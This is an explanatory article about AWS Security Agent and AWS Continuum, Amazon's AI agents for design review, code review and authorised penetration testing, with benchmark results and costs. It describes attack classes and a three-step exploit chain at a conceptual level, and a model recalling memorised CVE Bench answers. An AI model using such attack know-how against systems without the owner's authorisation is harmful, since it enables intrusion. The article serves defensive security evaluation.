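# AWS Security Agent: Amazon's autonomous agent for security review and penetration testing

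## What AWS Security Agent is and how the product has changed

AWS Security Agent is a security testing service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. It uses AI agents to look for security flaws in a customer's software. An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans a task and carries it out over many steps. The agents read design documents and source code. With the owner's permission, they also do penetration testing, which means attacking the running application to find out which flaws an intruder could use. AWS released a first version in December 2025 and made penetration testing generally available in March 2026. In June 2026 it made the service part of a larger product, AWS Continuum, and Amazon now mostly markets it as "Continuum for penetration testing".

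AWS Security Agent is for organisations that build software and have to keep it secure. According to AWS's FAQ, administrators set the security requirements and decide who may use the service, and users then start reviews and tests from a web application. A customer needs an AWS account, but the application under test can run in another company's cloud or in the customer's own data centre.

### Basic concepts

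A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in how it is set up, that lets someone do something the owner did not intend. For example, an online shop might display each invoice at a web address ending in a number. If the shop checks that a visitor has logged in but not that the invoice belongs to that visitor, anyone with an account can change the number and read a stranger's invoice. The missing check is the vulnerability. An exploit is a procedure, often a short program, that takes advantage of a vulnerability. In this case, it could be a script that counts upward through the invoice numbers and saves every page.

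Static testing means reading the code without running it. It covers rarely used parts of the program and can point to the exact line at fault. But it can miss context, since a check that seems to be missing from the invoice page may be in another component that every request passes through first. Static tools therefore tend to raise many false positives, which are alarms about flaws that do no harm.

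Dynamic testing means sending requests to the running application and checking the responses. If a response contains a stranger's invoice, the flaw is hard to dispute. But a dynamic tool can only test the pages it reaches, and a simple scanner won't flag a properly formatted invoice because it can't tell whose invoice it should be. Security engineers call this a business logic flaw, where the code runs without error but breaks a rule of the business.

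A penetration test is an authorised attack on a system to find flaws that a real attacker could exploit. Traditionally, a small team of specialists spends days or weeks probing the application, reading whatever code and documents the owner gives them, trying to chain small flaws into a serious one, and writing a report. The same actions without authorisation are usually a crime.

People use two public standards to identify and rate software flaws. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a catalogue of known vulnerabilities, each with its own number. For example, CVE-2021-44228 is "Log4Shell", a flaw in the widely used logging library Log4j that let attackers run their own code on a server by getting it to log a specially written line of text. CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) rates severity from 0 to 10, and Log4Shell scored 10. The score depends on factors such as whether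 an attacker can work over the network, whether the attack requires an account, and how much it damages the secrecy, correctness and availability of data.

The CVE catalogue mostly covers products that many organisations share. A flaw in one shop's invoice page would normally never enter it, so checking software against the catalogue would not find that flaw. Penetration tests exist largely to find such flaws. The score that usually accompanies a CVE entry describes the flaw in general and does not account for whether a particular company's copy of the software is open to the internet or has anything valuable behind it. Ranking flaws by what they would do to one business is separate work, and it later became the main selling point of AWS Continuum.

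### The problem Amazon set out to address

Amazon's case for the product starts with the argument that manual penetration testing is slow and expensive, so customers test only their most critical applications, and those only once a year or once a quarter. Many development teams, however, release new code every week or more often. A team that releases weekly and tests annually puts about fifty versions into use between tests, and any of them may contain a new vulnerability. Less important applications may never be tested, although an intruder can use one of them to reach the others.

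AWS has an obvious interest in describing manual testing this way, but the mismatch between annual tests and more frequent releases exists regardless of what AWS says. AI coding tools make it worse by increasing the amount of code a team can release. Testing more often with an automated tool does not guarantee finding what an annual human test would have found, so that claim needs evidence about the tool's performance.

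### The launch at re:Invent in December 2025

AWS presented the service on 2 December 2025 at re:Invent, its annual conference in Las Vegas, as one of three "frontier agents". The term is Amazon's own and has no agreed technical definition. In its launch article, Amazon said such agents work out how to reach a goal set by the user, can spread the work over many tasks and several agents at once, and can run for hours or days without anyone stepping in.

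The other two frontier agents handle development and operations. The Kiro autonomous agent writes and fixes code from a team's list of outstanding tasks and submits its changes for approval. AWS DevOps Agent investigates the causes of outages and recommends ways to prevent future ones.

Of the three jobs, penetration testing perhaps fits the label best. The goal is easy to state, many attacks can run in parallel, and a working exploit is fairly clear proof that an attack has succeeded. But the agent's independence also makes its mistakes more dangerous here, because the job is to break into systems.

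At launch, the service reviewed design documents before anyone had written the code, scanned pull requests (code changes that developers submit for approval before they are added to the main code), and ran penetration tests on request. A company could define its own security rules once, and the agent would check designs and code for violations of those rules and for common vulnerabilities. One early user, the photo-hosting company SmugMug, said the agent caught a business logic flaw that SmugMug's other tools would have missed.

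### From preview to finished product

AWS first offered the service as a free preview, its term for an unfinished release that customers can try. The preview was available in a single region, or geographic cluster of data centres. "General availability" means that AWS considers a function ready for ordinary commercial use.

AWS made penetration testing generally available in six regions on 31 March 2026. It also opened the service to applications outside its own cloud, including those in customers' data centres and on competing clouds such as Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. From then on, AWS charged for tests by the task-hour after a free trial. The wider reach made commercial sense because large companies seldom keep all their software with one provider, and a tester confined to AWS would have addressed only part of the problem Amazon said it wanted to solve.

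AWS next expanded the agent's code review. Full-repository review, which covers all of a project's stored code, entered preview on 12 May 2026, according to AWS's *Document history*, the dated list of changes to the user guide. Until then the agent had mainly reviewed code one proposed change at a time, which doesn't catch flaws that have been in the program for years.

AWS added threat modelling in June. A threat model lists the ways someone could attack a system, ideally before the system is built. The agent produces one from design documents, source code or both, and sorts the threats by STRIDE, a standard scheme whose initials stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The shop's invoice flaw would count as information disclosure. The user guide dates the function to 8 June, but AWS (2026) announced the public preview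 on 17 June, so the documentation seems to have gone up before the announcement.

Over the summer AWS mostly removed practical obstacles to using the agent. Private connections, which let the agent reach code on a company's internal network without exposing it to the public internet, went from preview on 16 June to general availability on 28 July. On 6 August AWS added instructions to the user guide for applications that email a login code, a step that would otherwise have stopped the agent from logging in. A week later it documented how to control spending by capping the task-hours per run, and how to retest old findings without repeating the whole penetration test.

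### Absorption into AWS Continuum

On 17 June 2026 AWS launched AWS Continuum, a platform for finding, ranking, proving and fixing security flaws, and made AWS Security Agent part of it. InfoQ's *AWS Continuum to Enable Agentic Code Security for Enterprises* (2026) lists four capabilities at launch: penetration testing, code review, threat modelling and a new one called "Continuum for code vulnerabilities".

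Amazon explained the launch differently from how it had described the problem six months earlier. In December 2025 it described a shortage of testing. In June AWS (2026) wrote that the most advanced AI models had made finding vulnerabilities faster and cheaper, and that the harder work was deciding which ones matter, proving they are real and getting them fixed. CIO Dive reported that Chet Kapoor, the AWS vice president responsible for security services, told an audience that Anthropic's Mythos model had "accelerated our plans significantly". If any customer can find thousands of possible flaws in a week, a tool that only finds more of them is less useful than before.

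Continuum for code vulnerabilities is the part that deals with the pile. AWS describes four phases in its introductory blog post:

1. Discovery. The system takes in the customer's existing backlog of reported flaws and adds the results of its own scan.
2. Prioritisation. It ranks each flaw by context: whether the affected component is in use, whether an attacker can reach it, whether it belongs to a live system, and what an attack would cost the business.
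3. Validation. It builds a working exploit in a sandbox, an isolated copy where an attack can do no damage, to show that the flaw is real.
4. Mitigation and remediation. It recommends a change to the network, to access rules or to the code itself, and checks a proposed patch with the same system that confirmed the flaw.

Continuum goes furthest beyond a CVSS score in how it ranks flaws. A flaw rated 9.8 on a machine that nobody outside can reach may be less urgent than one rated 6 on the payment page. It ranks flaws using information about the customer's infrastructure, permissions, network layout and code, as well as its documents, communications and business priorities. That is a lot of information for a company to hand over, and the quality of the ranking presumably depends on how much of it is accurate. The patch check is also limited, because repeating a known exploit shows whether the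 patch stops that exploit but not whether it would stop every variation.

The customer decides how much Continuum may do by itself. It starts in "learn" mode, in which it explains why it makes each recommendation and a person approves the action. The customer can later switch to "enforce" mode, in which Continuum makes some fixes automatically, according to the category of flaw and the level of risk that the customer has specified.

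The change affected both the name and the role of AWS Security Agent. Its penetration tests and code scans continued, but their results could now feed into Continuum's cycle of ranking and repair. The naming remains inconsistent, as AWS kept adding to a user guide under the old name through August, while its product page gives that name only as a former one.

AWS also moved to bring Continuum into developers' coding tools. In *AWS' OpenAI And Anthropic Coding Integrations To Drive AI Wins Via Security*, Haranas (2026) reported in August on integrations with Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Amazon's Kiro.

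### The modules of December 2026

AWS announced three more modules at the next re:Invent, on 1 December 2026, according to *AWS lâche les IA Mythos et GPT-6 Cyber sur les agents fantômes* (Boero, 2026). They extend Continuum well beyond the customer's own code. At the conference, AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, argued that companies will give AI agents only small tasks until they can trust the agents to behave as expected. *Agents at the center* (Albertson, 2026) connected the new security products with a year of break-ins that had made the security of agents a central topic.

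Continuum for software supply chain deals with code that the customer did not write. Most programs include dozens or hundreds of open-source packages, and attackers sometimes plant malicious ones, hoping that a developer or a developer's AI agent will install them. According to AWS's features page, the module examines new packages as they are published and blocks harmful ones before installation. It also supplies ready-made software images with serious flaws already patched. *AWS adds three Continuum security tools for AI agents* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the blocking also covers agent skills (packaged instructions that give an AI agent a new ability) and servers for the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to outside tools and data. AWS's features page describes blocking only for packages.

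Continuum for agents inventories the AI agents a company is running across AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, including "shadow" agents that were started without being registered. It also checks which models the agents use and whether they have more permissions than their purpose requires.

Continuum for threats handles attacks in progress. It combines warning signals from different systems into one description of what is happening, assesses whether the attack is real, and proposes a response, such as isolating a machine or locking stolen credentials. As with code fixes, a person approves every action at first, and the customer decides when to allow automatic ones.

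None of the three replaces penetration testing, which still has the clearest commercial status of the agent's functions. The table shows their status in early December 2026.

| Function | First release | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Penetration testing | Preview, 2 December 2025 | Generally available since 31 March 2026 |
| Code review | Preview, 2 December 2025; full repositories from 12 May 2026 | Preview as of June 2026 |
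| Threat modelling | Preview, June 2026 | Preview as of June 2026 |
| Continuum for code vulnerabilities | Gated preview, 17 June 2026 | No preview label |
| Continuum for software supply chain | 1 December 2026 | Preview |
| Continuum for agents | 1 December 2026 | Gated preview |
| Continuum for threats | 1 December 2026 | Gated preview |

Continuum for code vulnerabilities began as a gated preview, which customers had to apply to join. AWS now lists it next to penetration testing without the preview label, which suggests that it has left preview, though a dated notice would be better evidence. Code review and threat modelling seem to still be in preview. The user guide's history has an entry for the general availability of private connections, but up to 18 August it has no such entry for either function. AWS's December list of features does not show them as separate products.

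## How it reviews designs and code and runs a penetration test

AWS Security Agent has functions for each stage of building software. A company sets up an "agent space" for each application and connects its documents and code there, so that every function can use them. People can start the work from the web application or a coding tool, and a company's own programs can start it by sending commands through a public API. AWS advertises this API and documents its commands, although its customer guidance still includes an outdated answer that there is no public API.

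### Design review

Some flaws exist before anyone writes code. *Shift left or fall behind*, an article on AWS's community site, re:Post, gives the example of an interface whose design has no rule about who may see each record. The invoice flaw could begin this way. The developer follows the design, and a penetration test finds the problem only once the whole feature exists.

Design review compares a company's design documents with its security requirements, which an administrator writes or selects once for all applications. According to AWS's *Manage security requirements*, a custom requirement is ordinary text that describes which systems it covers, what counts as meeting or breaking it and, optionally, how to fix a violation. For example, a rule about encrypting stored customer data could exempt systems that store none. The agent can also draft requirements from a company's policy documents,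 but a later upload to the same pack of requirements replaces everything in it, including rules written by hand.

AWS also supplies ready-made packs, including one for PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard. It warns that the packs don't assess compliance or guarantee that a company will pass an audit.

According to AWS's *Create a design review*, the user uploads up to five files of text or diagrams, totaling at most 6 MB, and usually gets results within minutes. A finding can be "non-compliant", meaning the design breaks a requirement, or "insufficient data", meaning the documents don't show whether it does. The distinction is useful because design documents leave a lot out, such as encryption that the system uses but the document never mentions.

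### Threat modelling

Design review looks for breaches of written rules, while threat modelling starts from the system itself. The agent can model an unbuilt system from design documents alone, or the current system from source code alone. AWS's *Create a threat model* explains that when the agent has both, the documents set the scope, such as a new checkout feature, and the code shows what the feature will connect to.

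The agent produces a description of the system and a list of threats. The description covers the components, how data moves between them, what needs protection, and the trust boundaries. A trust boundary is a point where data passes between parts that deserve different levels of trust, such as from a visitor's browser to the shop's server. The description can also include the agent's assumptions, which are worth reading first because a wrong one can invalidate every threat that depends on it.

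Each threat names who could carry out the attack, what they could do, what conditions they would need and what harm would follow. It also has a severity level, a recommendation and, where the agent had the code, the files that support it. The agent classifies threats under STRIDE. In an online shop, the six categories could look like this:

- **Spoofing:** someone poses as another customer.
- **Tampering:** someone changes the price in an order.
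- **Repudiation:** a customer denies placing an order, and the shop has no reliable record of it.
- **Information disclosure:** someone reads a stranger's invoice.
- **Denial of service:** someone floods the shop with requests until it stops responding.
- **Elevation of privilege:** an ordinary customer gains an administrator's powers.

People can correct a threat's severity, dismiss a threat or add one the agent missed, according to AWS's *Review threats from a threat model*. This stage does not test whether an attack works, so the threats are still hypotheses. A company can use the finished model to direct the penetration test towards the areas of highest risk.

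### Code review

The agent reviews a pull request once a developer marks it as ready. It examines the changed code and posts its findings as comments, or posts "No issues identified", according to AWS's *Review code security findings in GitHub pull requests*. A team can reduce false alarms with a file that lists folders to skip and gives up to 20 hints, such as a note that a particular server is trustworthy. The agent uses the hints to filter its findings after the initial analysis, so a wrong or outdated hint could hide a real flaw. It reads the file from the main branch, so a developer cannot suppress findings about a pull request by editing the file in that same pull request.

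A company's own tools can also submit a file of changed lines through the API. AWS's *Run a differential code scan with S3* explains that this scan reports only on the changed lines but uses the full repository as context. The context can reveal a change that looks harmless by itself but breaks a login check elsewhere. The scan returns at most 30 findings, with the most severe first.

According to AWS's May 2026 description, the agent starts a full-repository review by building a profile of the application that covers where input enters, how data flows, who may do what, and which defences exist. A coordinating agent then sends specialised agents to the riskiest parts, and they can follow leads into other files. After the system removes duplicates and weak candidates, a separate validator rereads the code behind each remaining finding and looks for evidence for and against it. The validator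 rejects a finding only if the evidence against it is at least as strong as the evidence for it. Each finding separates what the agent verified in the code from what it could not verify, such as the customer's network setup.

AWS describes a real case of SQL injection, a flaw in which user input becomes part of a database command. A conventional scanner would have flagged the line that ran the command, but the agent traced the problem to the shared function that was supposed to reject dangerous input. None of the function's five rule sets blocked a character that mattered for that database, and another procedure skipped the function. Fixing only the flagged line would have left the wider weakness in place.

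Reading code can't show whether an attack would succeed, so AWS (2026) added "simulated validation" in June. If the customer turns it on, the agent builds a copy of the application in a sandbox, starts it and tries to exploit the suspected flaws. According to AWS's *Create a code review*, this typically adds one to three hours and works only for self-contained applications that can run in Docker, a common system for packaging software with everything it needs. The sandbox can reach only a fixed list of outside domains, so an online shop that must contact its payment provider to start might fail to run. The API labels a flaw that the agent could not reproduce differently from a validation that failed, and only the first label is evidence about the flaw.

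The agent can also write fixes. It opens a pull request if the repository is private, but not if it's public, because the request would reveal the flaw before it was fixed. For a public GitHub repository, for example, the customer downloads the changes and applies them privately.

### How a penetration test runs

The customer first specifies the web addresses to attack, which must belong to domains it has proved it controls. AWS's *Create a penetration test* lists the other settings. The customer can exclude types of attack or pages, such as one that deletes data, and can name outside services that the agent may use to log in but must not attack. The customer can also supply test accounts, source code, design documents and descriptions of the application's interfaces. Testers call a test "white-box" if they have the source code and "black-box" if they don't.

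AWS described the architecture in a February 2026 post, when penetration testing was still in preview, so some details may have changed. The agent starts a test by signing in, using a language model and fixed program logic to find the login page, enter the credentials and keep the session open. It does this through a web browser, as a person would. The customer can add written directions for an unusual login. Accounts with different roles are especially useful because they let the agent check whether an ordinary user can reach administrator functions.

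Several scanners then run in parallel to establish a baseline. A network scanner records traffic to and from the application and notes endpoints (addresses where the application accepts requests) that may be vulnerable. In a white-box test, a code scanner also analyses the source code and writes descriptions of it for the other agents.

AWS calls the next phase "managed execution". The system works through a fixed set of tasks for each major risk type, which ensures that it at least tries the standard attacks. AWS's guidance lists 13 risk types that customers can include or exclude:

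| Risk type | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Arbitrary file upload | The application accepts harmful files |
| Code injection | The application runs program code hidden in a user's input |
| Command injection | Input reaches the server's operating system as a command |
| Cross-site scripting | An attacker's script runs in another visitor's browser |
| Insecure direct object reference | The application hands over a record without checking who is asking, as with the invoices |
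| JSON Web Token vulnerabilities | The application mishandles the signed tokens that identify users |
| Local file inclusion | Input makes the application load a file that it should not |
| Path traversal | Input gives access to files outside the website's own folder |
| Privilege escalation | A user gains powers that belong to a higher role |
| Server-side request forgery | An attacker uses the server to reach internal systems |
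| Server-side template injection | Input becomes part of a page template that the server executes |
| SQL injection | Input becomes part of a database command |
| XML external entity | Software that reads XML files follows a reference planted by an attacker |

The list has since grown. AWS's API reference page *Pentest* lists 28 risk types that a customer can exclude, including default passwords, weak cryptography and business logic flaws. Two are the catch-alls "other" and "unknown".

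Fixed tasks can't cover everything peculiar to one application, so in "guided exploration" the system writes a new plan from the endpoints, confirmed findings and code descriptions gathered so far. It looks for unexplored parts of the application and for flaws that might combine, then creates tasks to test them and adapts those tasks to the application's responses. For example, if a fixed task has shown that one customer can read another's invoices, a sensible new task would be to test whether the refund page lacks the same access check.

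Worker agents carry out the tasks in both phases. Each specialises in certain risk types and has tools for them. A worker can write and run code, search a public database of known vulnerabilities, and use a fuzzer, which sends an application many unusual inputs to see how it reacts. Each task has a time limit. The worker reports any suspected flaw in a set format that includes the endpoint and the evidence.

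### Validation and scoring

AWS acknowledges that language models can write convincing descriptions of flaws that don't exist. The system treats every worker's report as unconfirmed until something else has checked it.

Where possible, that check is deterministic: an ordinary program applies a fixed test that always gives the same result for the same evidence. For example, such a program could establish whether a planted script ran in a browser. A business logic flaw, such as the one in the invoice page, would be harder to check this way. For risk types without a deterministic check, specialised agents independently repeat the steps of the attack to try to exploit the flaw.

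Security experts at AWS have also written assertions, plain-language statements of what the agent must prove to show that an attack of a given kind is real. For the invoice flaw, an assertion might require proof that the invoice belongs to one account, that the request came from another, and that the second account had no right to see it. The agent has to supply structured evidence for these claims. AWS argues that this is much harder to get around than a narrow automatic check, which may pass for the wrong reason. But a model still has to judge the evidence, so the method is less certain than a good deterministic test.

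By default, the agent reports findings of high or medium confidence and hides those it could not verify. This spares engineers many false alarms, but the hidden findings may include real flaws.

The system then uses a language model to work out a CVSS score. AWS's *Severity ratings and CVSS metrics* explains that each finding shows the separate judgements behind its rating, such as whether the attacker needs a victim's help. An engineer who disagrees can see which judgement to dispute. The rating may also reflect the customer's wishes, since AWS's API description, *Finding*, includes a field where an "alignment agent" explains how it adjusted the result to customer preferences.

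### Reports, fixes and re-tests

The customer can download the results as a PDF with a summary for managers, the scope and methods of the test, and details of each finding. AWS (2026) introduced these reports in March, with filters for risk, confidence and other criteria. In May, AWS (2026) added a verification script for each confirmed finding. Engineers can download the script, fill in settings such as credentials, and run it against the application to check the flaw themselves.

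If the customer has connected the source code, the agent can propose a fix for each finding, either automatically once it confirms the flaw or when someone asks. According to AWS's *Remediate a penetration test finding*, the agent delivers fixes the same way as in code review, as a pull request for a connected private repository or as a downloadable file of changes for code the customer has uploaded to AWS storage.

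After deploying a fix, the customer can re-test it. The agent signs in again and repeats only the validation steps for the selected findings, without searching for new flaws. AWS's *Revalidate penetration test findings* defines a finding as "active" if the agent reproduced the flaw and "resolved" if it could not. A "resolved" flaw may still be present, since the agent can fail to repeat an attack for reasons other than a successful repair.

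### How three weaknesses become one attack

AWS's best argument for using agents is that they can connect flaws that look minor or harmless separately. AWS gave this example in March 2026:

1. A comment field accepts a hidden script. When an administrator opens the page, the script captures the administrator's session cookie, the code that keeps a browser logged in. By itself, this is a medium-severity flaw with a CVSS score of 6.1.
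2. With that cookie, the attacker can use the application as the administrator. This step has no score.
3. The administrators' area includes a page that displays the application's settings, with the password for the customer database in plain text. AWS rates this exposure 9.8, or critical.

Separate tools would each miss part of the problem. A static tool might flag the comment field, but as one medium-severity problem among hundreds, and developers usually fix more severe ones first. It would not flag the settings page, because the code does what its developers intended. A dynamic scanner that logs in as an ordinary user never reaches that page. Software that monitors live systems for intruders would detect valid requests that appear to come from an administrator.

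The agent had the source code, which showed that the page exposed the password. It also had the product requirements document, which showed that the developers had built the page for troubleshooting and relied on the login system to keep outsiders away. A stolen administrator session gets an attacker past that protection. According to AWS, the agent then tested each step and proved that the whole attack worked.

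AWS does not name the customer, and the comparison somewhat favours its own product. A dynamic scanner with an administrator's account could reach the settings page, although it might not recognise the danger. The 9.8 is also hard to reconcile with the CVSS 3.1 formula, under which a flaw that requires administrator rights can score at most 9.1 and one that requires a victim to act at most 9.6. The reasoning still holds with a somewhat lower score, because a team that saw only the 6.1 would put off a repair that protects its entire customer database. But the reasoning depends on the customer handing over the code and documents, because without them the agent would have had to discover the settings page by attacking the application.

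### Limits of the design

A test has limited computing time, and the agent has to choose how to use it. If it pursues each lead in depth, it may run out of time after covering only a few parts of the application. If it tries everything briefly, it will probably miss flaws that take several different approaches to find. AWS's design mixes the two, and its February post says that finding a better method, which would adapt to different applications and flaws, is an open research question. Customers can limit the time further by capping the task-hours. AWS (2026) says that a test stops when it reaches its cap and keeps its findings so far, but any remaining attacks go untried.

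Two tests of an unchanged application can also produce different findings, because language models don't always respond to the same situation in the same way. AWS suggests running several tests and combining the results, which costs more. When a finding disappears between two full tests, this variation makes it harder to tell whether the developers fixed the flaw or the agent missed it the second time.

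For the same reason, AWS does not guarantee that the agent will discover and test every important part of an application. The logs list the endpoints the agent found and the actions it took, so a team that knows its software can look for gaps. AWS also says in its guidance that the product is not a professional penetration testing service, and suggests that security professionals check and extend its findings.

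Customers cannot preview the agent's plan, because the agent develops it during the test. They can follow the logs as the test runs and stop it if it goes in a direction they don't want. AWS says most tests finish within 16 hours, so someone may have to watch overnight to catch a mistake as it happens.

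## How well it finds vulnerabilities, and at what cost

Recall is the share of an application's real flaws that a tool finds, and precision is the share of the tool's reports that describe real flaws. A tool that reports everything suspicious will have high recall but low precision. Recall is harder to measure because nobody knows how many flaws an ordinary application contains, so testers use applications whose flaws they already know.

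### Amazon's scores on CVE Bench

Amazon's main published evidence comes from CVE Bench, a public set of 40 vulnerable web applications. Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025) built *CVE-Bench* from 40 real CVEs in free, open-source software, each with a CVSS score of at least 9.0. The targets include WordPress plugins, online shops and AI tools. The researchers rebuilt each application in a sandbox and reproduced a working exploit, which typically took 5 to 24 hours of work per flaw.

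An AI agent passes a task if a program called a grader confirms that it has achieved any one of eight results, such as logging in as the administrator or reading a secret database table. In March 2025 the best agents exploited 13% of the flaws when given a short description of each flaw and five attempts at it.

In February 2026 AWS reported three scores for AWS Security Agent:

- **92.5% (37 of 40), with help.** The agent had explicit instructions about what to capture, as in a hacking contest, and the grader checked after every action whether the attack had worked.
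- **80% (32 of 40), without help.** The agent had neither the instructions nor the grader, and had to judge its own success from how the application behaved.
- **65% (26 of 40), with a different language model.** The training data of this model ended before CVE Bench came out.

The grader helps most with "blind" flaws, where an attack works but the application shows no sign of it. An agent with a grader can keep trying until it gets confirmation, which no real application would provide. AWS considers the 80% result closer to real conditions.

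AWS ran the third test because it had noticed the agent recalling answers. In one log, the model recognised a WordPress plugin called HT Mega and named its published vulnerability, CVE-2023-37999, before checking whether an attack was possible. Such recall is useful against a website running an outdated public plugin, but not against code that a customer wrote, which has no published entry to recall.

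The drop from 32 to 26 is hard to interpret. The agent may have lost memorised answers, but the substitute model may also have been worse at hacking in general. Chance could explain part of the drop too, since results vary between runs and AWS gives only one figure for each condition. The substitute model may also have memorised some of the answers. The 40 CVEs became public in May and June 2024, about nine months before the benchmark, so a model trained in between could have read about them.

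When AWS made penetration testing generally available in March, it quoted only the 92.5%, without mentioning the instructions or the grader. The February scores seem to be the latest Amazon has published for the agent.

Other companies' models have since made the benchmark less informative. *CyberEvolver* (2026), a paper about hacking agents that improve themselves, lists a February 2026 score of 90% on 34 of the 40 tasks for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. In April OpenAI reported slightly better results for GPT-5.5 and said its security experts considered the benchmark's vulnerabilities "relatively straightforward". These scores are not strictly comparable with Amazon's, because AWS used a later version of CVE Bench that corrected faults in the original. But if a general-purpose model can get about 90%, Amazon's 92.5% is weak evidence that its system of specialised agents adds much.

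CVE Bench also measures only whether an agent can exploit a flaw and does not count false alarms. Each task centres on one critical flaw, whereas a customer's application may have dozens of less serious ones.

### A competitor's test on 25 planted flaws

GMO Flatt Security, a Japanese company that sells a rival agent called Takumi, ran a test closer to ordinary use. Its *Takumi (Blackbox) Benchmark Report* (2025) is dated 5 December, three days after Amazon launched its agent in preview. The company built an online shop with 25 known flaws and tested both agents on it. Each agent had an ordinary user's account and an administrator's account, but no hints or source code.

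AWS Security Agent found 5 of the 25 flaws (20% recall), and all its reports were correct (100% precision). Takumi found 17 (68% recall), with a precision of 80% for the findings it marked as high-confidence and 63.9% overall. AWS Security Agent finished in about 3 hours and Takumi in about a day.

A competitor designed this test, chose the flaws and judged the results. It tested a very early version of Amazon's product without giving it source code, which AWS says considerably improves accuracy. Many of the planted flaws, such as a weak password policy or an error message that reveals whether an account exists, were not among the risk types AWS listed.

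A fairer measure of the agent's core work is its recall on the flaws that Amazon says it looks for. Seven of the 25 descriptions clearly match one of the 13 risk types in AWS's guidance:

| Planted flaw | AWS Security Agent | Takumi |
|---|---|---|
| Command injection in the report generator | Found | Missed |
| Path traversal in email templates | Found | Found |
| Harmful file accepted as a profile picture | Found | Found |
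| Server-side request forgery through product images | Missed | Found |
| Cross-site scripting in review comments | Missed | Found |
| Access to other users' orders | Missed | Found |
| XML external entity in a file upload | Missed | Found |

On this count, Amazon's agent found 3 of 7 flaws and Takumi found 6 of 7. The count involves some judgement, because the other two flaws that Amazon's agent found were data leaks, which could also be classed as access-control failures. Including them would make the scores 5 of 9 for Amazon and 8 of 9 for Takumi. On either count, Amazon's agent scores higher than its 20% but lower than Takumi.

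Missing the orders flaw is notable because it is almost the same as the invoice flaw, which a penetration test should catch. Takumi found the orders flaw under the same conditions.

The perfect precision is less impressive than it sounds because it rests on few findings. Some of these were general advice, such as adding a missing browser security header, which GMO Flatt Security apparently did not count as false alarms. Other tools also raise few false alarms. The security firm Doyensec tested Aikido and XBOW in spring 2026. *Modern AI-powered Pentesting Tools In-Depth benchmark*, published by Escape, another vendor, gives Doyensec's false-alarm rates as 4% for Aikido and 3% for XBOW. That comparison does not include AWS Security Agent.

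Amazon has changed the product a lot since December 2025, including by adding more risk types, so the 20% is not a reliable estimate of its current recall. Repeating the test on the current version, with source code, would be much more useful.

### What Amazon, its customers and analysts have said

AWS says on its features page that the agent finds critical vulnerabilities with precision and recall "matching human penetration testers". It says it based this claim on tests of hundreds of applications with customers and Amazon's own penetration testers. Readers can't check the claim because the page has no figures for the agent or the humans.

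AWS's user guide is more modest, stating that the agent is not a professional penetration testing service. It recommends the agent during development, when hiring professionals would be premature or impractical, or when a team needs tests too often to hire professionals each time. This wording may partly be legal caution, but it fits the available evidence better than the claim that the agent equals humans.

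Amazon has also published statements from customers, which it naturally selected. In its March announcement, AWS quoted three:

- HENNGE, a Japanese software company, said the agent provided insights that its manual testing had not, and cut the usual testing time by more than 90%.
- Scout24, which runs German property websites, said the agent found a critical flaw, exploitable by anyone on the internet, that other approaches had missed.
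- Bamboo Health, an American health technology company, said the agent revealed issues it typically would not see "even from human pentesting teams".

The three customers' statements are good evidence that the agent finds real flaws that other methods miss, but weak evidence of its recall (the share of all flaws that it finds), because a second tester often finds something the first one missed. None of the customers reports what human testers found and the agent missed, which a reader would also need to know to compare the two.

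In a quote in AWS's launch post, SmugMug mostly praised the agent's speed and price, saying that tests finished in hours rather than days and cost a fraction as much as manual testing.

Analysts commented on the idea before much evidence was available. Computer Weekly's *AWS targets vulnerable code with security agent* (2025) quoted Melinda Marks of the research firm Omdia as saying that conventional tools send developers alerts without helping them decide what to fix first. She thought the agent could connect security work across the development process. In January, S&P Global (2026) called application security testing a main area for proving the value of AI agents, but warned that teams would need to check whether the findings were accurate and useful enough for critical applications.

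### Trials by users

Users have published more detailed accounts. These accounts can't show the agent's overall recall, because nobody knows how many flaws the applications contained, but two users planted a flaw to see whether the agent would find it.

In *I ran AWS Security Agent's full pipeline on my personal project* (2026), a developer tested a small quiz application with about 3,500 lines of code. The developer had deliberately left dummy administrator credentials in the repository. Pull-request review missed them because it examined only changed lines, and those files had not changed. The penetration test read the whole repository and reported the credentials as a critical flaw, one of 17 findings. The agent then wrote a fix, which the developer checked and merged.

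Amazon has since added full-repository review, which should cover this gap. Results also varied within the same trial. The first design review found no problems, but a second review of the same documents reported a problem with how secrets were protected. Although the developer had added two rules between the reviews, the finding was unrelated to them.

Nolan's *AWS Security Agent*, an article for the software company CodeLink, describes a trial on a larger system that the company's team had already reviewed. The penetration test produced 23 findings, one of them critical and five of high severity. It also found a loophole that the team had planted in its test environment. After checking the findings, the team decided that some didn't matter much, but others were real problems that its manual process had missed. CodeLink is an AWS partner and sells related services, so it has some interest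 in a good result.

CodeLink also reported that architecture diagrams were not enough for a useful design review, so the team had to describe the system in detailed plain text. The login system needed extra configuration. Its penetration test took about 45 hours, although AWS says that most finish within 16.

In a third trial, a developer tested a client's web application and described the results in a DEV Community post called *AWS Security Agent*. Code review produced 18 findings and the penetration test produced 16, in a little over nine hours of combined running time. About half of the findings overlapped, so there were fewer than 34 separate flaws.

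The best finding took several steps. The agent noticed that part of the application accepted requests without a login and used text from those requests to build a web address. The agent added a "#" to the text, which made the server contact a domain the agent controlled, and confirmed the attack when the server's request arrived. The developer judged every finding relevant, but noted that a couple required inside knowledge, such as the value of a secret setting.

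False alarms are probably a bigger risk in code review than in penetration testing. Seven of the eight code-review findings Nolan described were real gaps, although the agent could not see protections outside the code.

In September 2026, Amazon released a test to measure this problem in AI models generally, using 14,822 code samples, many of which look vulnerable but are safe. AWS's *The state of AI for security* reports that 12 general-purpose models given a simple prompt flagged 41% to 99% of the safe code as vulnerable. When the testers required proof of an exploit, the models raised fewer false alarms but missed 7% to 44% of the real flaws.

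The test covered models that gave a single answer, not products that check their findings in several steps, so its error rates do not apply to AWS Security Agent. Amazon advises buyers to ask vendors how often their tools are wrong, but it does not seem to have published that figure for its own agent.

### What a penetration test costs

Amazon charges $50 per task-hour, which is one of the agent's tasks running for one hour. The price was the same in late November 2026 as in March. When it introduced the price, AWS said an average test used about 24 task-hours, which comes to $1,200.

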